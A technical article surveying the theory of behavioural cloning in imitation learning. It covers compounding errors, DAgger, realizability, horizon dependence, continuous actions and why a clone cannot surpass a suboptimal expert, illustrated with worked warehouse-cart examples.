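# Can Imitating an Expert Match Optimal Performance? The Limits of Behavioural Cloning

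## The question and the terms it needs

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. Its simplest and most widely used method is behavioural cloning, in which a learner trains to predict which action the expert took in each situation, then acts on its own predictions. Engineers have applied the method to self-driving cars, robot control and video games. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction, the task on which language models train, as a special case of behavioural cloning. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one).

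Copying an expert is attractive because nobody has to write down what success means. Foster, Block and Misra note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that showing a robot how to grasp an object is easy, while designing a score that produces good grasping can be hard. But demonstrations record what the expert did and leave out how well it worked. It is therefore not clear whether a copy can reach the best performance the task allows, can reach only the expert's level, or will fall short of both however many demonstrations it gets.

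### States, actions and returns

The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state, a description of its present situation. It takes an action, collects a reward (a number that scores the step) and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. An episode consists of H decisions, and H is the horizon. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the total reward it collects on average over an episode:

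J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

The average runs over the chance events in the environment and over any randomness in the policy itself.

For example, a cart might follow a painted line through a warehouse for ten decisions, so H = 10. Each decision that moves the cart along the line earns one point. A cart that leaves the line cannot get back and earns nothing more. The best policy always stays on the line and has a return of 10. If the line bends at the sixth decision, a cart that turns there and stays on the line earns five more points, one for each of decisions six to ten, while a cart that drives straight on earns none.

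The value function, written Q, gives the expected reward from a given state to the end of the episode if the system takes a given action and follows a given policy afterwards. At the bend, Q is 5 for turning and 0 for driving on. Driving on is only one wrong action out of ten, but it loses half the points in the episode, so counting wrong actions is a poor guide to lost return.

### How a clone learns

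Behavioural cloning has three stages. In the recording stage, the expert completes n episodes, and a log records the sequence of states and actions but not the rewards.

In the fitting stage, an engineer chooses a set of candidate policies, written Π, such as all the settings of a neural network's weights. An algorithm then searches Π for the candidate that best predicts the logged actions. The crudest score is the number of wrong predictions. Engineers usually use the logarithmic loss instead, which is log(1/p) for each logged action, where p is the probability the candidate gave to that action. The loss is about 0.1 if the candidate gave the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave it 0.1. Minimising the sum of these losses is the same as maximum likelihood, which means choosing the candidate under which the logged actions are most probable.

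In the last stage the fitted policy runs by itself. This differs from ordinary supervised learning (fitting labelled examples) because each action influences the states that follow. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe the difficulty using two distributions of states. The fit minimises error on the states the expert's behaviour produces, but the return depends on those the learner's behaviour produces. After one mistake, the learner may reach a state that appears nowhere in the log and make further mistakes from there (compounding errors).

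This form of imitation is offline, meaning that the log is complete before learning begins and the expert is not consulted afterwards. In interactive imitation, the expert continues to give advice during learning. Ross and colleagues proposed the best-known interactive procedure, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It begins with a clone fitted to the expert's episodes. The clone then acts, and the expert labels every state the clone reached with the action it would have taken there. The algorithm adds these labelled states to the data, fits a new policy to everything collected so far, and repeats. After the last round, it keeps the policy that did best on validation. The data therefore include the expert's actions in states the learner reached through its own mistakes. However, the expert has to remain available during training, which is impractical in many applications. The learner still receives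 no reward signal.

### Two parts of the loss

Write J* for the highest return that any policy can achieve in the task. The distance between a clone and that optimum splits in two once the expert's return is subtracted and added back:

J* − J(learner) = [J* − J(expert)] + [J(expert) − J(learner)]

The left bracket is the expert's shortfall and the right is the imitation gap, a term that appears in the subtitle of Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues' *Of Moments and Matching* (2021).

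Back in the warehouse, suppose the expert always pauses for the first decision, out of a habit left over from when a door stood there. The pause earns nothing, so J(expert) = 9. A clone fitted to a handful of demonstrations copies the pause every time, but it misses the bend in four episodes out of ten. When it makes the turn it collects 9 points. When it misses, it keeps only the 4 points from decisions two to five. Its return is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7, and the identity reads:

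10 − 7 = [10 − 9] + [9 − 7]

More demonstrations can shrink the 2-point loss towards zero, because they include more examples of the bend. They don't reduce the 1-point loss, because every new demonstration contains the pause and nothing in the log marks it as a loss. The expert's shortfall can never be negative, but the imitation gap would be negative if a clone failed to learn the pause and still made every turn, because it would then score higher than the expert.

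Much of the theory concerns the imitation gap alone. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, define a learner's "suboptimality" as the expert's return minus the learner's. Foster and colleagues stress that their expert can be any policy, not necessarily an optimal one. Both papers use π* for the expert, though elsewhere it usually means the optimal policy. A theorem in this literature that suboptimality vanishes can therefore hold for a clone that performs badly, if the expert performs just as badly. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), by contrast, assumes an expert whose return is within some ε of the optimum and bounds how far the clone's return falls below the optimum. By the identity above, that shortfall is at most ε plus the imitation gap.

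### What "constant" means

A learner suffers constant sub-optimality when its loss of return does not shrink towards zero as the number of demonstrations grows. The expert's shortfall is constant in this sense whenever it is above zero. For the imitation gap the matter is less simple, because a claim that the gap stays large can mean either of two things:

- *Fixed problem:* there is one problem, and some c > 0, such that the gap on that problem is at least c for every n.
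- *Shifting worst case:* there is some c > 0 such that for every n there is a problem, possibly a different one each time, on which the gap is at least c.

The two statements use nearly the same words in a different order. The fixed-problem claim implies the worst-case claim, since the same problem will serve for every n, but a larger warehouse shows that the reverse does not hold. Suppose the warehouse has K aisles, each episode starts in an aisle picked at random, and the correct opening turn varies between aisles without any pattern, so a learner can copy it only in aisles that a demonstration has covered. After n demonstrations, the expected share of uncovered aisles is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. With 100 aisles, that share is about 37% after 100 demonstrations and about 0.004% after 1,000. In any warehouse of fixed size, the gap shrinks to zero as n grows. But if the warehouse can be chosen after n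 is known, setting K = n keeps the uncovered share close to 37%, whether n is a hundred, a thousand or a million.

Learning theorists have long argued about which order to prefer. The standard framework, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, requires a guarantee that holds uniformly over all data sources. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, call this uniformity very pessimistic because it lets the worst case change with the sample size, whereas in practice the source stays fixed while the engineer collects more data. They instead study "universal" guarantees, which must hold for every source but may require more examples for some than for others. *Differentially-Private Bayes Consistency* (2022) describes this change as reversing the order of quantifiers. Bousquet and colleagues show that some classification problems are not PAC learnable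 even though the error falls exponentially fast for every source. Lower bounds are harder to prove in the universal setting. As *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) explains, a PAC proof can use a different hard case at each sample size, but a universal proof needs a single case that stays hard at all of them.

Both kinds of result occur in imitation, and one paper contains both. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study a learner trained by maximum likelihood on an expert's answers to questions, all of them correct. In Theorem 1, they choose a distribution of questions for each number of demonstrations, spread out enough that nearly every test question is new. Maximum likelihood doesn't constrain the learner's answers to new questions, so its accuracy can be arbitrarily close to zero. Even then, only some of the policies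 that tie for maximum likelihood fail. If the distribution over their countable set of questions is held fixed, the share of unseen questions shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, and so does the failure. Theorem 2 is a fixed-problem result with one question and one expert. The maximum-likelihood policy is unique, and its accuracy stays below the chosen level at every sample size.

The fixed-problem result is more serious for someone building a system, because it means that collecting more demonstrations won't help and something else about the method has to change. A worst-case result may mean only that nobody can guarantee in advance how many demonstrations will be enough.

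Some lower bounds do not assert constant sub-optimality in either sense. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that for any learner there is a problem with an imitation gap of at least order |S|H²/N, where |S| is the number of states, H the horizon and N the number of expert trajectories. This is worded like the shifting worst case, but when |S| and H are fixed, the bound falls as N grows.

The horizon is a second source of confusion. Suppose a learner loses 0.2 points per decision on average, as the cart does against its expert (2 points over 10 decisions). It loses 2 points per episode at H = 10 and 200 at H = 1,000, but the quality of its behaviour is the same, because a total loss proportional to H is a constant loss per decision. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides the imitation gap by the horizon and examines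 whether this average imitation gap goes to zero as episodes get longer. It does for a learner that makes mistakes in the first few decisions and then matches the expert, because the fixed total loss is spread over more steps. Longer episodes and more demonstrations are separate limits, and a gap can go to zero in one but not the other.

### Whether the candidates include the truth

Most guarantees for behavioural cloning assume realizability, which means that the expert's policy belongs to Π, the learner's set of candidate policies. Misspecification occurs when this assumption fails. Suppose the expert slows the cart because of a warning sign it passed three decisions ago, but every candidate in Π chooses its action from the current camera image alone. If the image is the same with or without the earlier sign, no candidate behaves as the expert does. Rohatgi and colleagues list other causes,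 including a model too small for the distribution it has to represent and a weak student model trained on a powerful teacher's outputs.

They also give a form of guarantee that separates what data can fix from what it cannot. With D² for the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie, the aim is a learner that satisfies

D²(learner, expert) ≤ C · min over π in Π of D²(π, expert) + (statistical error)

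The distributions here are over whole episodes. The statistical error goes to zero as n grows. The minimum does not depend on n, and Rohatgi and colleagues call it irreducible, since no learner that selects its policy from Π can get closer to the expert than the closest member of Π. The factor C, which is at least 1, measures how much worse the algorithm may do than that closest member.

A clone can match the expert's return even when no policy in Π matches the expert's behaviour. For example, if the expert tosses a coin to choose between two equally good routes and every policy in Π always takes the same one, Π is misspecified but the clone loses no return. Realizability also depends on whether the candidates are policies or reward functions. Joshi and colleagues compare the assumption that a small set contains the expert's policy with the assumption that a small set contains the true reward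 function, which defines which answers are correct. The second assumption can hold when the first fails, because a rule for marking answers does not determine which of many correct answers an expert prefers to write.

Cloning reaches the optimum when four conditions hold. First, the expert is optimal, so its shortfall is zero. Second, the learner observes everything the expert uses to choose its actions. Swamy and colleagues say much of the field assumes this without stating it, and add that with powerful enough models it puts the learner in the realizable setting. Third, the set of candidate policies contains the expert's, which is what realizability means. Fourth, there are enough demonstrations for the learner to fit that policy closely. Under realizability, Foster and colleagues prove a bound on the imitation gap that falls to zero as demonstrations accumulate. The cart that learned from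 a pausing expert can satisfy every condition except the first, so with a long enough log its return rises from 7 to 9 but no higher.

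## Errors that disappear with more demonstrations

The number of demonstrations a clone needs depends heavily on the horizon, because the clone's mistakes change the states it meets next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic estimate of this effect, showing that a clone's loss can grow with the square of the horizon even if the clone rarely errs on the expert's own recordings.

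### The H²ε bound

Suppose each decision earns between 0 and 1 point and the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. The clone's error rate, ε, is the probability that it would choose a different action from the expert in the states the expert visits, averaged over the H decisions of an episode. An engineer can estimate ε by testing the clone on demonstrations held back from training.

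To get from ε to the return, imagine that the clone and the expert start in the same state and meet the same chance events. Until they first disagree they pass through identical states, so the recordings are a fair guide to what the clone will do. The probability that they disagree somewhere in the episode is at most the sum of the H separate probabilities, which is Hε. After a disagreement the recordings are no guide at all, and the clone may lose every point still available, which is at most H. Therefore

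J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ Hε × H = H²ε

One factor of H counts the opportunities to slip, and the other counts the points that a slip can cost.

With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the clone would choose correctly 99.9% of the time in a test on held-back recordings, which amounts to one mistake per ten episodes on the expert's states. The bound still allows a loss of 10 points out of 100. If a mistake is equally likely at every decision and always fatal, the actual loss is about 4.9 points, because mistakes come on average halfway through the episode. The loss gets close to 10 only if the mistakes come at the start.

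Ross and Bagnell gave a small example in which this happens, and Janson (2024), in *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, works through one of the same form. It has three states: a start, a good state that pays 1 point per decision, and a bad state that pays nothing. The expert moves from the start to the good state and stays there, earning H − 1 points. The clone does the same with probability 1 − Hε, but with probability Hε it goes to the bad state and stays there. In the states the expert visits, the clone can err only at the start, so its error rate averaged over H decisions is Hε/H = ε. Any mistakes in the bad state do not count towards ε because the expert never goes there. The expected loss is Hε(H − 1), or 9.9 points in the case above, compared with a bound of 10.

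The effect can also occur without a trap that ends the episode. Ross and colleagues cite an earlier example by Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. With ε = 0.001, his formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes over 100 items when the model predicts from its own previous output, compared with 0.1 when it always receives the correct previous item.

### DAgger and recoverability

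Ross and Bagnell addressed this by letting the learner influence which states the expert labels. One of their two algorithms trains a separate policy for each decision, in order, on the states that the earlier policies produce. This is impractical for long episodes because it needs H policies. DAgger, the interactive procedure introduced earlier, keeps a single policy. When collecting new states in round i, it takes the expert's action at each decision with probability βᵢ and the current clone's action otherwise. It sets β₁ = 1, so the first round is an ordinary recording of the expert. In the simplest version, β is zero in every later round, so the clone chooses all the actions.

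The analysis replaces the expert with the clone one decision at a time. Consider a run in which the clone controls the first t decisions and the expert the rest, and compare it with one in which the clone hands over a decision earlier. The two runs differ only at decision t. If the clone's action there matches the expert's, the switch costs nothing. If it doesn't, the switch costs at most

μ = max over states s and actions a of [Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, a)]

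where Q assumes that the expert takes over afterwards. This μ is the recoverability parameter: the most that a single wrong action can cost if an expert handles everything that follows. Adding up the H switches gives a loss of at most μHε.

In the three-state example, suppose the expert would leave the bad state at the next decision if it were ever there. A wrong turn then loses 1 point, so μ = 1, and the bound at H = 100 and ε = 0.001 is 0.1 points instead of 10. If the bad state has no exit, μ = 99 and the new bound is barely better than the old one, because the expert's advice helps only when the learner can recover from a mistake.

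However, the two bounds use different error rates. In H²ε, ε is the error rate on the expert's states, while in μHε it is the error rate on the states the clone itself reaches, which can be harder to keep small. Ross and colleagues bound this second error using a result from online learning, the theory of making predictions in rounds. They show that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to H, at least one of the clones has an error rate on the states it reaches close to that of the best single candidate on all the states collected. If no candidate can represent the expert on those collected states, more rounds can't reduce the error below some minimum.

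Experiments by Ross and colleagues show how much the choice of training states can matter. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person demonstrated laps of a track floating in space, and a linear controller learned to steer from a 25 × 19 pixel image. Each round added one lap, about 1,000 labelled images. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps, which Ross and colleagues attributed to the laps being very similar and so containing little about recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

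The cloning result looks like constant sub-optimality, and for that controller it may have been. A weighted sum of pixel colours is unlikely to reproduce a person's steering exactly, so ε probably had a minimum above zero, and more laps would not have brought H²ε to zero. The same thing happened in Super Mario Bros., where the expert always jumped well before an obstacle and the clone often got stuck right against one. DAgger's clones learned to get unstuck and travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of around 4,200 to 4,300. On handwritten words, where the only input that depends on earlier predictions is the previous letter, the gain was much smaller, with character accuracy rising from 83.6% to 85.5%.

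### Counting demonstrations instead of errors

Ross and Bagnell's three-state example assumes a clone with a given error rate rather than a given number of demonstrations. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that cloning matches the expert's performance on this example after a single demonstration. The expert always makes the same choices, so one recording contains everything the clone needs. The example shows how much a small error can hurt performance, but not how quickly the error shrinks with more demonstrations.

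Rajaraman and colleagues bound this error for tabular tasks, which have a finite set of states and in which learning the right action in one state reveals nothing about any other. A clone of a deterministic expert copies the recorded action in each state the demonstrations cover and takes an arbitrary action in every other state. After n demonstrations, its error rate is at most of order |S|/n, where |S| is the number of states. Substituting this rate for ε in the H²ε bound, where H is the number of steps in an episode, limits the gap between the expert's and the clone's performance to order |S|H²/n.

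If the expert randomises, the clone should instead play each action as often as the expert did in that state. This policy also minimises log loss. Rajaraman and colleagues show that its expected loss comes only from episodes in which the clone reaches a state missing from the demonstrations. This gives a bound of order |S|H² log n / n, whatever the number of actions. The more natural proof, which compares the clone's action probabilities with the expert's state by state, gives a bound that shrinks much more slowly as n grows and worsens with the number of actions.

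Their lower bound, |S|H²/n, matches this upper bound up to the logarithmic factor. It holds even for a learner that can query the expert throughout its own n episodes, as DAgger does. In a state that no episode has reached, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where any action leads, and the problems used to prove the bound are built so that a wrong guess there is disastrous. In these problems μ is of order H, so the lower bound doesn't conflict with DAgger's guarantee.

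These formulas give large error bounds even with thousands of demonstrations. With 50 states and H = 100, |S|H²/n is 500,000/n, ignoring constants. With 5,000 demonstrations, the bound is 100 points, the total reward available in an episode, so it guarantees nothing. It falls to 10 points with 50,000 demonstrations and to 1 point with 500,000.

A learner that knows the environment's dynamics, for example because it has an accurate simulator, can do better. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm, Mimic-MD, copies the expert in recorded states. In other states, it picks actions by comparing the behaviour a candidate policy would produce with the demonstrations. For a deterministic expert, its gap is at most of order |S|H^{3/2}/n, or 1 point instead of 10 at 50,000 demonstrations. The simulator adds no information about the expert's choices, but the learner can use it to predict where its own guesses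 would lead.

### Why one factor of H can go

Foster and colleagues later showed that cloning often avoids the quadratic dependence on H. Their argument again runs the clone and expert side by side. Let ρ be the probability that the two disagree anywhere in an episode, and R the most reward an episode can pay. The gap is then at most Rρ. Ross and Bagnell's proof bounds ρ by Hε, which can be too large by a factor of up to H because mistakes may cluster in the same episodes. A clone that errs at twenty decisions in one episode and at none in the next nineteen has the same ε as a clone that errs once in every episode, but its ρ is twenty times smaller.

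It is possible to bound ρ directly. Suppose every candidate in Π is deterministic and one of them is the expert's policy. A candidate that disagrees with the expert somewhere in a fraction ρ of episodes will agree with all n demonstrations with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ρn). The chance that any candidate this bad survives is therefore at most |Π|e^(−ρn). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ gives

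ρ ≤ log(|Π|/δ) / n

The horizon H does not appear in this bound. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 1%, ρ is at most 0.018. If the maximum reward per episode is 100 points, the gap is at most 1.8 points. The older analysis bounds ε by the same 0.018 but multiplies it by H² = 10,000, which gives a bound of 184 points, more than the maximum reward.

This short argument requires the clone to fit the demonstrations perfectly. If training stops with some errors left, a clone chosen by counting wrong predictions can again lose an amount that grows with an extra factor of H. Log loss is more forgiving. Foster and colleagues prove that a clone trained with it on a deterministic expert satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

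J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

and that stopping the fit slightly early adds an error with no extra H. Their proof measures the distance between whole episodes instead of single decisions. Its central step is that ρ is the same whether the expert or the clone is in control. An episode without any disagreement is equally likely under both, so the episodes with one must also have equal total probability. The shift from the expert's states to the clone's, which caused all the trouble in the original analysis, then costs nothing.

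### Two results that seem to disagree

When every decision can earn a point, R = H and Foster and colleagues' bound grows in proportion to H. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid growth in proportion to H². Both theorems are correct, and their rates differ because the size of Π differs.

In a warehouse with 50 locations and 100 decisions per episode, the clone has to learn only 50 actions if the expert's action depends only on the location. An action demonstrated at decision 7 still applies at decision 80 in the same location. With |A| actions there are |A|^|S| possible policies, so log|Π| = |S| log|A|, which does not depend on H. If the expert's action can also depend on the time step, the clone has to learn 5,000 actions, and a demonstration shows only one of them per time step. Then log|Π| becomes H|S| log|A|, and substituting this into Foster and colleagues' bound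 brings back the second factor of H. This agrees with the result of Rajaraman and colleagues, who allow the expert to follow a different rule at every step.

In the first case, called parameter sharing, the policies at different steps use the same parameters. Nearly all practical imitation learning works this way, with one network making every decision. A language model does too, since it applies the same weights to each new token.

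Sharing also changes the case for DAgger. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and μ = 1, in which every learner has a gap of order H/n, even if it can query the expert. So in the realizable setting, there are some sets of candidate policies for which interaction cannot improve the dependence on H. Interaction can still help in other ways. They describe a two-decision task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but the second action can easily correct any mistake. DAgger only has to learn the correction, while a clone has to learn the pattern. They concede that this example is contrived, but say that interaction is likely to be useful in practice and that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to show why.

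### Experts who randomise

Randomness in the expert slows learning. Suppose the expert begins each episode by tossing a fair coin to choose between two aisles, one that gives 1 point per decision and one that gives none. With H = 100, its expected return is 50 points. A clone trained on 100 demonstrations copies the observed frequencies, which are typically 5 percentage points away from 50%, so its expected return is typically 5 points away from the expert's. Halving this gap to 2.5 points takes four times as many demonstrations.

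The general bound has the same form, where σ² is the variance in reward that comes from the expert's random choices, measured through Q and added up over the episode. Foster and colleagues show that the gap is at most of order √(σ² log|Π| / n), plus a term that shrinks nearly as fast as 1/n. In the coin example, σ = 50 and σ/√n = 5. In the worst case, σ is of order H, and the learner needs about H² demonstrations even with full parameter sharing. No algorithm can do better in general, even if it can consult the expert. If no single action changes the expected reward by more than a fixed amount in either direction, σ² and the number of demonstrations needed grow only in proportion to H.

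This result is also compatible with the rate of close to 1/n, rather than 1/√n, that Rajaraman and colleagues prove for randomising experts, because their theorem is about the average gap over many repetitions of the whole learning process. In the coin example that average is exactly zero, because the clone beats the expert as often as it falls short. A single clone will still typically score 5 points above or below the expert. Foster and colleagues suspect that the faster average rate holds only for tabular tasks.

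### Measurements at different horizons

Foster and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon, H, using trained neural networks as experts. They gave each clone the same architecture as its expert but newly randomized initial weights, which guaranteed realizability. They scaled rewards so that the expert's average total was at most 1. On that scale, their theory predicts no dependence on H, which corresponds to linear growth in H when every decision can earn a reward.

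In experiments that varied the episode length H from 50 to 500, the gap stayed roughly the same in Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk by controlling its joints. It shrank slightly in the Atari game Beamrider, where the learner chooses among 9 actions from the screen image, perhaps because a longer episode contains more examples. However, a small transformer that had to close sequences of brackets correctly did worse as the sequences grew longer, and performance in a driving task declined slightly. In both of these tasks, the expert's network also became more complex by a standard measure, the product of the sizes of its weight matrices, and the increase was much larger in the bracket task. This fits the theory, in which a longer task can require a larger Π, though the measure is only a proxy.

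These experiments support the theorem under its own assumptions. But a human driver doesn't share the clone's architecture, so the results provide little evidence about whether imitating people is equally insensitive to the horizon.

### When actions are continuous

All the bounds so far depend on how often the clone chooses exactly the expert's action. Requiring an exact match is reasonable for a turn at a junction or a token of text. But a steering angle is a real number, and a clone that predicts 12.001 degrees where the expert steered 12 counts as wrong. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, illustrate this with functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is at most 1. From n noiseless samples, a learner can approximate any such function with an error of order 1/n, but in the worst case it matches the function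 exactly with probability zero. The error rate ε is then 1 for every n, so the bounds above give no useful guarantee.

The important factor is instead how the environment responds to small deviations. Simchowitz and colleagues consider systems in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody steers and when the expert does, and the expert's policy is smooth and deterministic. Small errors can still grow rapidly in such a system, even though we would expect them to fade.

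A steering rule that stabilises one system can destabilise another. Let x be a cart's distance from its line and u the steering input. In system A the next distance is 0.5x + u, and in system B, where the motor is wired in reverse, it is 0.5x − u. Without steering, the distance halves at every step in both. The expert for A steers u = −0.6x and the expert for B steers u = +0.6x, so each leaves −0.1x in its own system. But A's rule applied in B gives 0.5x + 0.6x = 1.1x, as does B's rule applied in A. The deviation then grows by 10% per step, so a thousandth of a millimetre becomes about 14 millimetres after 100 steps.

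In this toy case the log would reveal the wiring. Simchowitz and colleagues' construction hides it: the demonstrations are too few to settle which of two systems the learner is in. Steering nothing would be safe in either, but it would be a poor imitation of the expert. Their theorem compares two errors. The first, εₙ, is the error a learner can achieve on the expert's own states. It falls as a power of n, and in one version of the problem it is of order 1/n. The second is the error when the learner acts, which for some system in the family is at least a constant times

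min{1.05^H · εₙ, c}

where c depends on how sharply the learner's policy is allowed to bend. Since 1.05¹⁰⁰ is about 131, offsetting the compounding at H = 100 takes about 131 times as many demonstrations in the version where εₙ is 1/n. At H = 200 it takes about 17,000 times as many.

The result covers every algorithm that learns only from the log, even if it is also given the reward, provided that the policy it produces is "simple". A simple policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and adds only noise that is the same in every state. The construction fails if any of these restrictions is dropped. That may partly explain why two techniques are popular in robotics: action chunking, in which the robot carries out several predicted actions before looking again, and diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise. These techniques are usually justified on the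 grounds that experts have several ways of doing a task, but the theorem suggests that they may help even when the expert has only one.

Simchowitz and colleagues ran these methods on a hard system of this kind. Errors compounded badly under ordinary cloning with squared error. A diffusion policy did better, and chunks of 4 or 8 actions improved it further. However, applying no control or random control resulted in smaller errors than any of the learned policies, because the system settles by itself.

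A further theorem shows that if the environment may be unstable, errors compound exponentially for any method without interaction, however complex its policies. Another shows that plain cloning works with limited compounding if the expert keeps the system stable and its demonstrations cover the states widely enough. The worst case is not typical of every continuous task, since Foster and colleagues saw no growth in error with the horizon on Walker2d, which also has continuous actions.

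### Rounding the actions

One way to return to the discrete theory is quantisation, which means dividing the range of each action into bins and predicting the bin. Robot policies built on transformers can treat the bins as tokens. The learner can again agree exactly with the expert, now on the bin, and can be trained with log loss. But quantisation introduces a rounding error, and Simchowitz and colleagues warn that this error can also compound exponentially with the horizon.

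How much the rounding error compounds depends on the system's stability. Suppose that, with the expert in control, a disturbance of size d changes the state by at most Cρᵏd after k further steps, where ρ is now a decay rate below 1. If rounding moves each action by at most d, the total effect is at most Cd/(1 − ρ), however long the episode. For a steering range from −1 to 1 divided into 256 equal bins, d is about 0.004. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the state stays within about 0.04 of where the unrounded expert would have been. If the system instead amplifies disturbances by 10% per step, no single bound holds for every episode length.

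This calculation applies when the expert acts with rounded controls during recording, so that the log contains the states that rounded actions lead to. If an engineer rounds the labels afterwards, the logged states differ slightly from those the clone will visit, and the original difficulty returns in a milder form. Rounding is also the only source of error here that more demonstrations alone cannot remove, because with a fixed grid the clone converges on the rounded expert. To approach the real expert, the engineer has to make the bins finer as data accumulate, which enlarges the set of candidates the data must distinguish.

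### Slow is not the same as constant

None of these gaps is constant sub-optimality, except the one from rounding on a fixed grid, provided that the candidates include the expert's policy. For a given task, |S|H²/n, H log|Π|/n and σ/√n all go to zero as n grows. So does the exponential bound for continuous actions, because 1.05^H is constant for fixed H. That bound is a lower bound, so its shrinking does not prove that the gap shrinks, but the gap does go to zero if the dynamics and both policies are smooth. Each step can then enlarge an existing deviation by at most some fixed factor, so the total enlargement over a fixed number of steps is finite, and the deviation goes to zero as the error on the expert's states does.

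The horizon therefore determines how many demonstrations are needed to match the expert, not whether matching is possible. In practice, that number may be more than a team can collect. In the example with 50 states and 100 decisions, the guarantee only applies above 5,000 demonstrations, so it doesn't help a team with 1,000. The team's options include collecting more data, sharing parameters across time, using a simulator and going back to the expert, all of which address the shortage of demonstrations. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help if the model could not represent the expert, or if it had learned to treat its own past actions as the expert's.

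### States that nobody visits

Even a perfect guarantee of this type covers only the states that the imitator itself reaches. A clone that matches the expert in every state the expert visits earns the same return, however it would behave elsewhere. This is harmless for a single agent, because the clone never reaches those other states, but it matters when another agent can choose to lead it there.

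In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang and colleagues (2024) study a learner that coordinates a group of agents by recommending an action to each, after watching an expert coordinator do so. The value of the recommendations is the return when every agent follows them. The regret is the most any one agent could gain by disobeying while the others comply. They show that a learner can match the expert's value exactly and still have far greater regret.

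For example, suppose a dispatcher directs two carts through an aisle that fits only one at a time, and each cart earns 1 point for every decision it spends in the aisle. The expert dispatcher alternates, so over 100 decisions each cart earns 50 points. If a cart goes out of turn, the expert keeps the other one in the aisle for the next ten decisions. The offending cart gains 1 point and normally loses 5. It benefits only if it goes out of turn at the last decision, when no time is left for the penalty. A clone of the dispatcher learns to alternate perfectly, but the demonstrations include no cart going out of turn, so it doesn't learn the penalty. It may let the offending cart keep the aisle, and a cart that goes out of turn at the first decision could then earn 100 points instead of 50.

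The clone's value equals the expert's, but its regret is 50 points and the expert's is 1. More demonstrations don't change this, because both carts obey in every one and the expert's penalty never appears. The loss is constant in the fixed-problem sense, although the imitation gap is zero. To remove it, Tang and colleagues need either an expert whose demonstrations also cover the states that disobedience leads to, or one who will say what it recommends in those states.

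## Copying an expert who is not optimal

Even when the imitation gap reaches zero, the clone keeps the expert's shortfall.

Suppose a cart must choose a turn at each of 100 junctions. Turn A earns 1 point, turn B earns nothing, and the cart reaches the next junction either way. An expert who takes A 90% of the time, making each mistake independently of the others, earns 90 points on average. As demonstrations accumulate, the clone's probability of taking A settles at 0.9. It then loses an average of 0.1 points per decision, or 10 points over the episode, compared with always taking A. More demonstrations do not reduce this loss, so the clone has constant sub-optimality in the fixed-problem sense.

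Log loss even penalises a policy for correcting the expert's mistakes. A candidate that takes A with probability 0.9 has an average loss of 0.325 per decision on this expert's log. One that takes A with probability 0.99 would earn 99 points, but its loss is higher, at 0.470. A candidate that always takes A has infinite loss, because the log contains some B turns.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write in their survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, that people are often confused about how a mimic could outperform its expert, and that in general it isn't meant to. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) report results consistent with this in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, where they cloned demonstrators of limited skill on two simulated robots and seven Atari games. The clone scored below the demonstrator's average on six of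 the nine tasks and above it on three. In Breakout, the demonstrator averaged 34.5 points and the clone 29.75, while in Seaquest the figures were 524 and 530. The largest gain was in Q*bert, from 770 to 1,014, but the clone's scores there had a standard deviation of 721.

### Why actions alone cannot promise more

A different method might try to outperform the expert using the same log. In the junction example, a learner that always takes A earns 100 points, compared with the expert's 90. But the log contains no rewards, so it would look the same if B were the turn that earned points. The expert would then earn only 10 points, and the learner would earn none.

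The same argument works for any task. Let d(s, a) be the expected number of times per episode that a policy takes action a in state s, so that its return is the sum of d(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions. If the learner's counts differ from the expert's anywhere, consider the reward function

r(s, a) = d_expert(s, a) − d_learner(s, a)

Under this reward,

J(expert) − J(learner) = sum of [d_expert(s, a) − d_learner(s, a)]² > 0

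Rescaling r to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't change the sign. So every departure from the expert that changes what happens in an episode does worse than the expert under some reward function. If the reward is unrestricted, we cannot rule that function out from the log.

Swamy and colleagues treat imitation as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent then picks the reward function under which that policy does worst relative to the expert. They assume the set of reward functions is closed under negation, so if it contains f it also contains −f. A policy that beats the expert under f falls short by the same amount under −f, so the learner's worst-case loss can never be negative. Copying the expert gives a worst-case loss of zero, which is therefore the lowest possible in this game.

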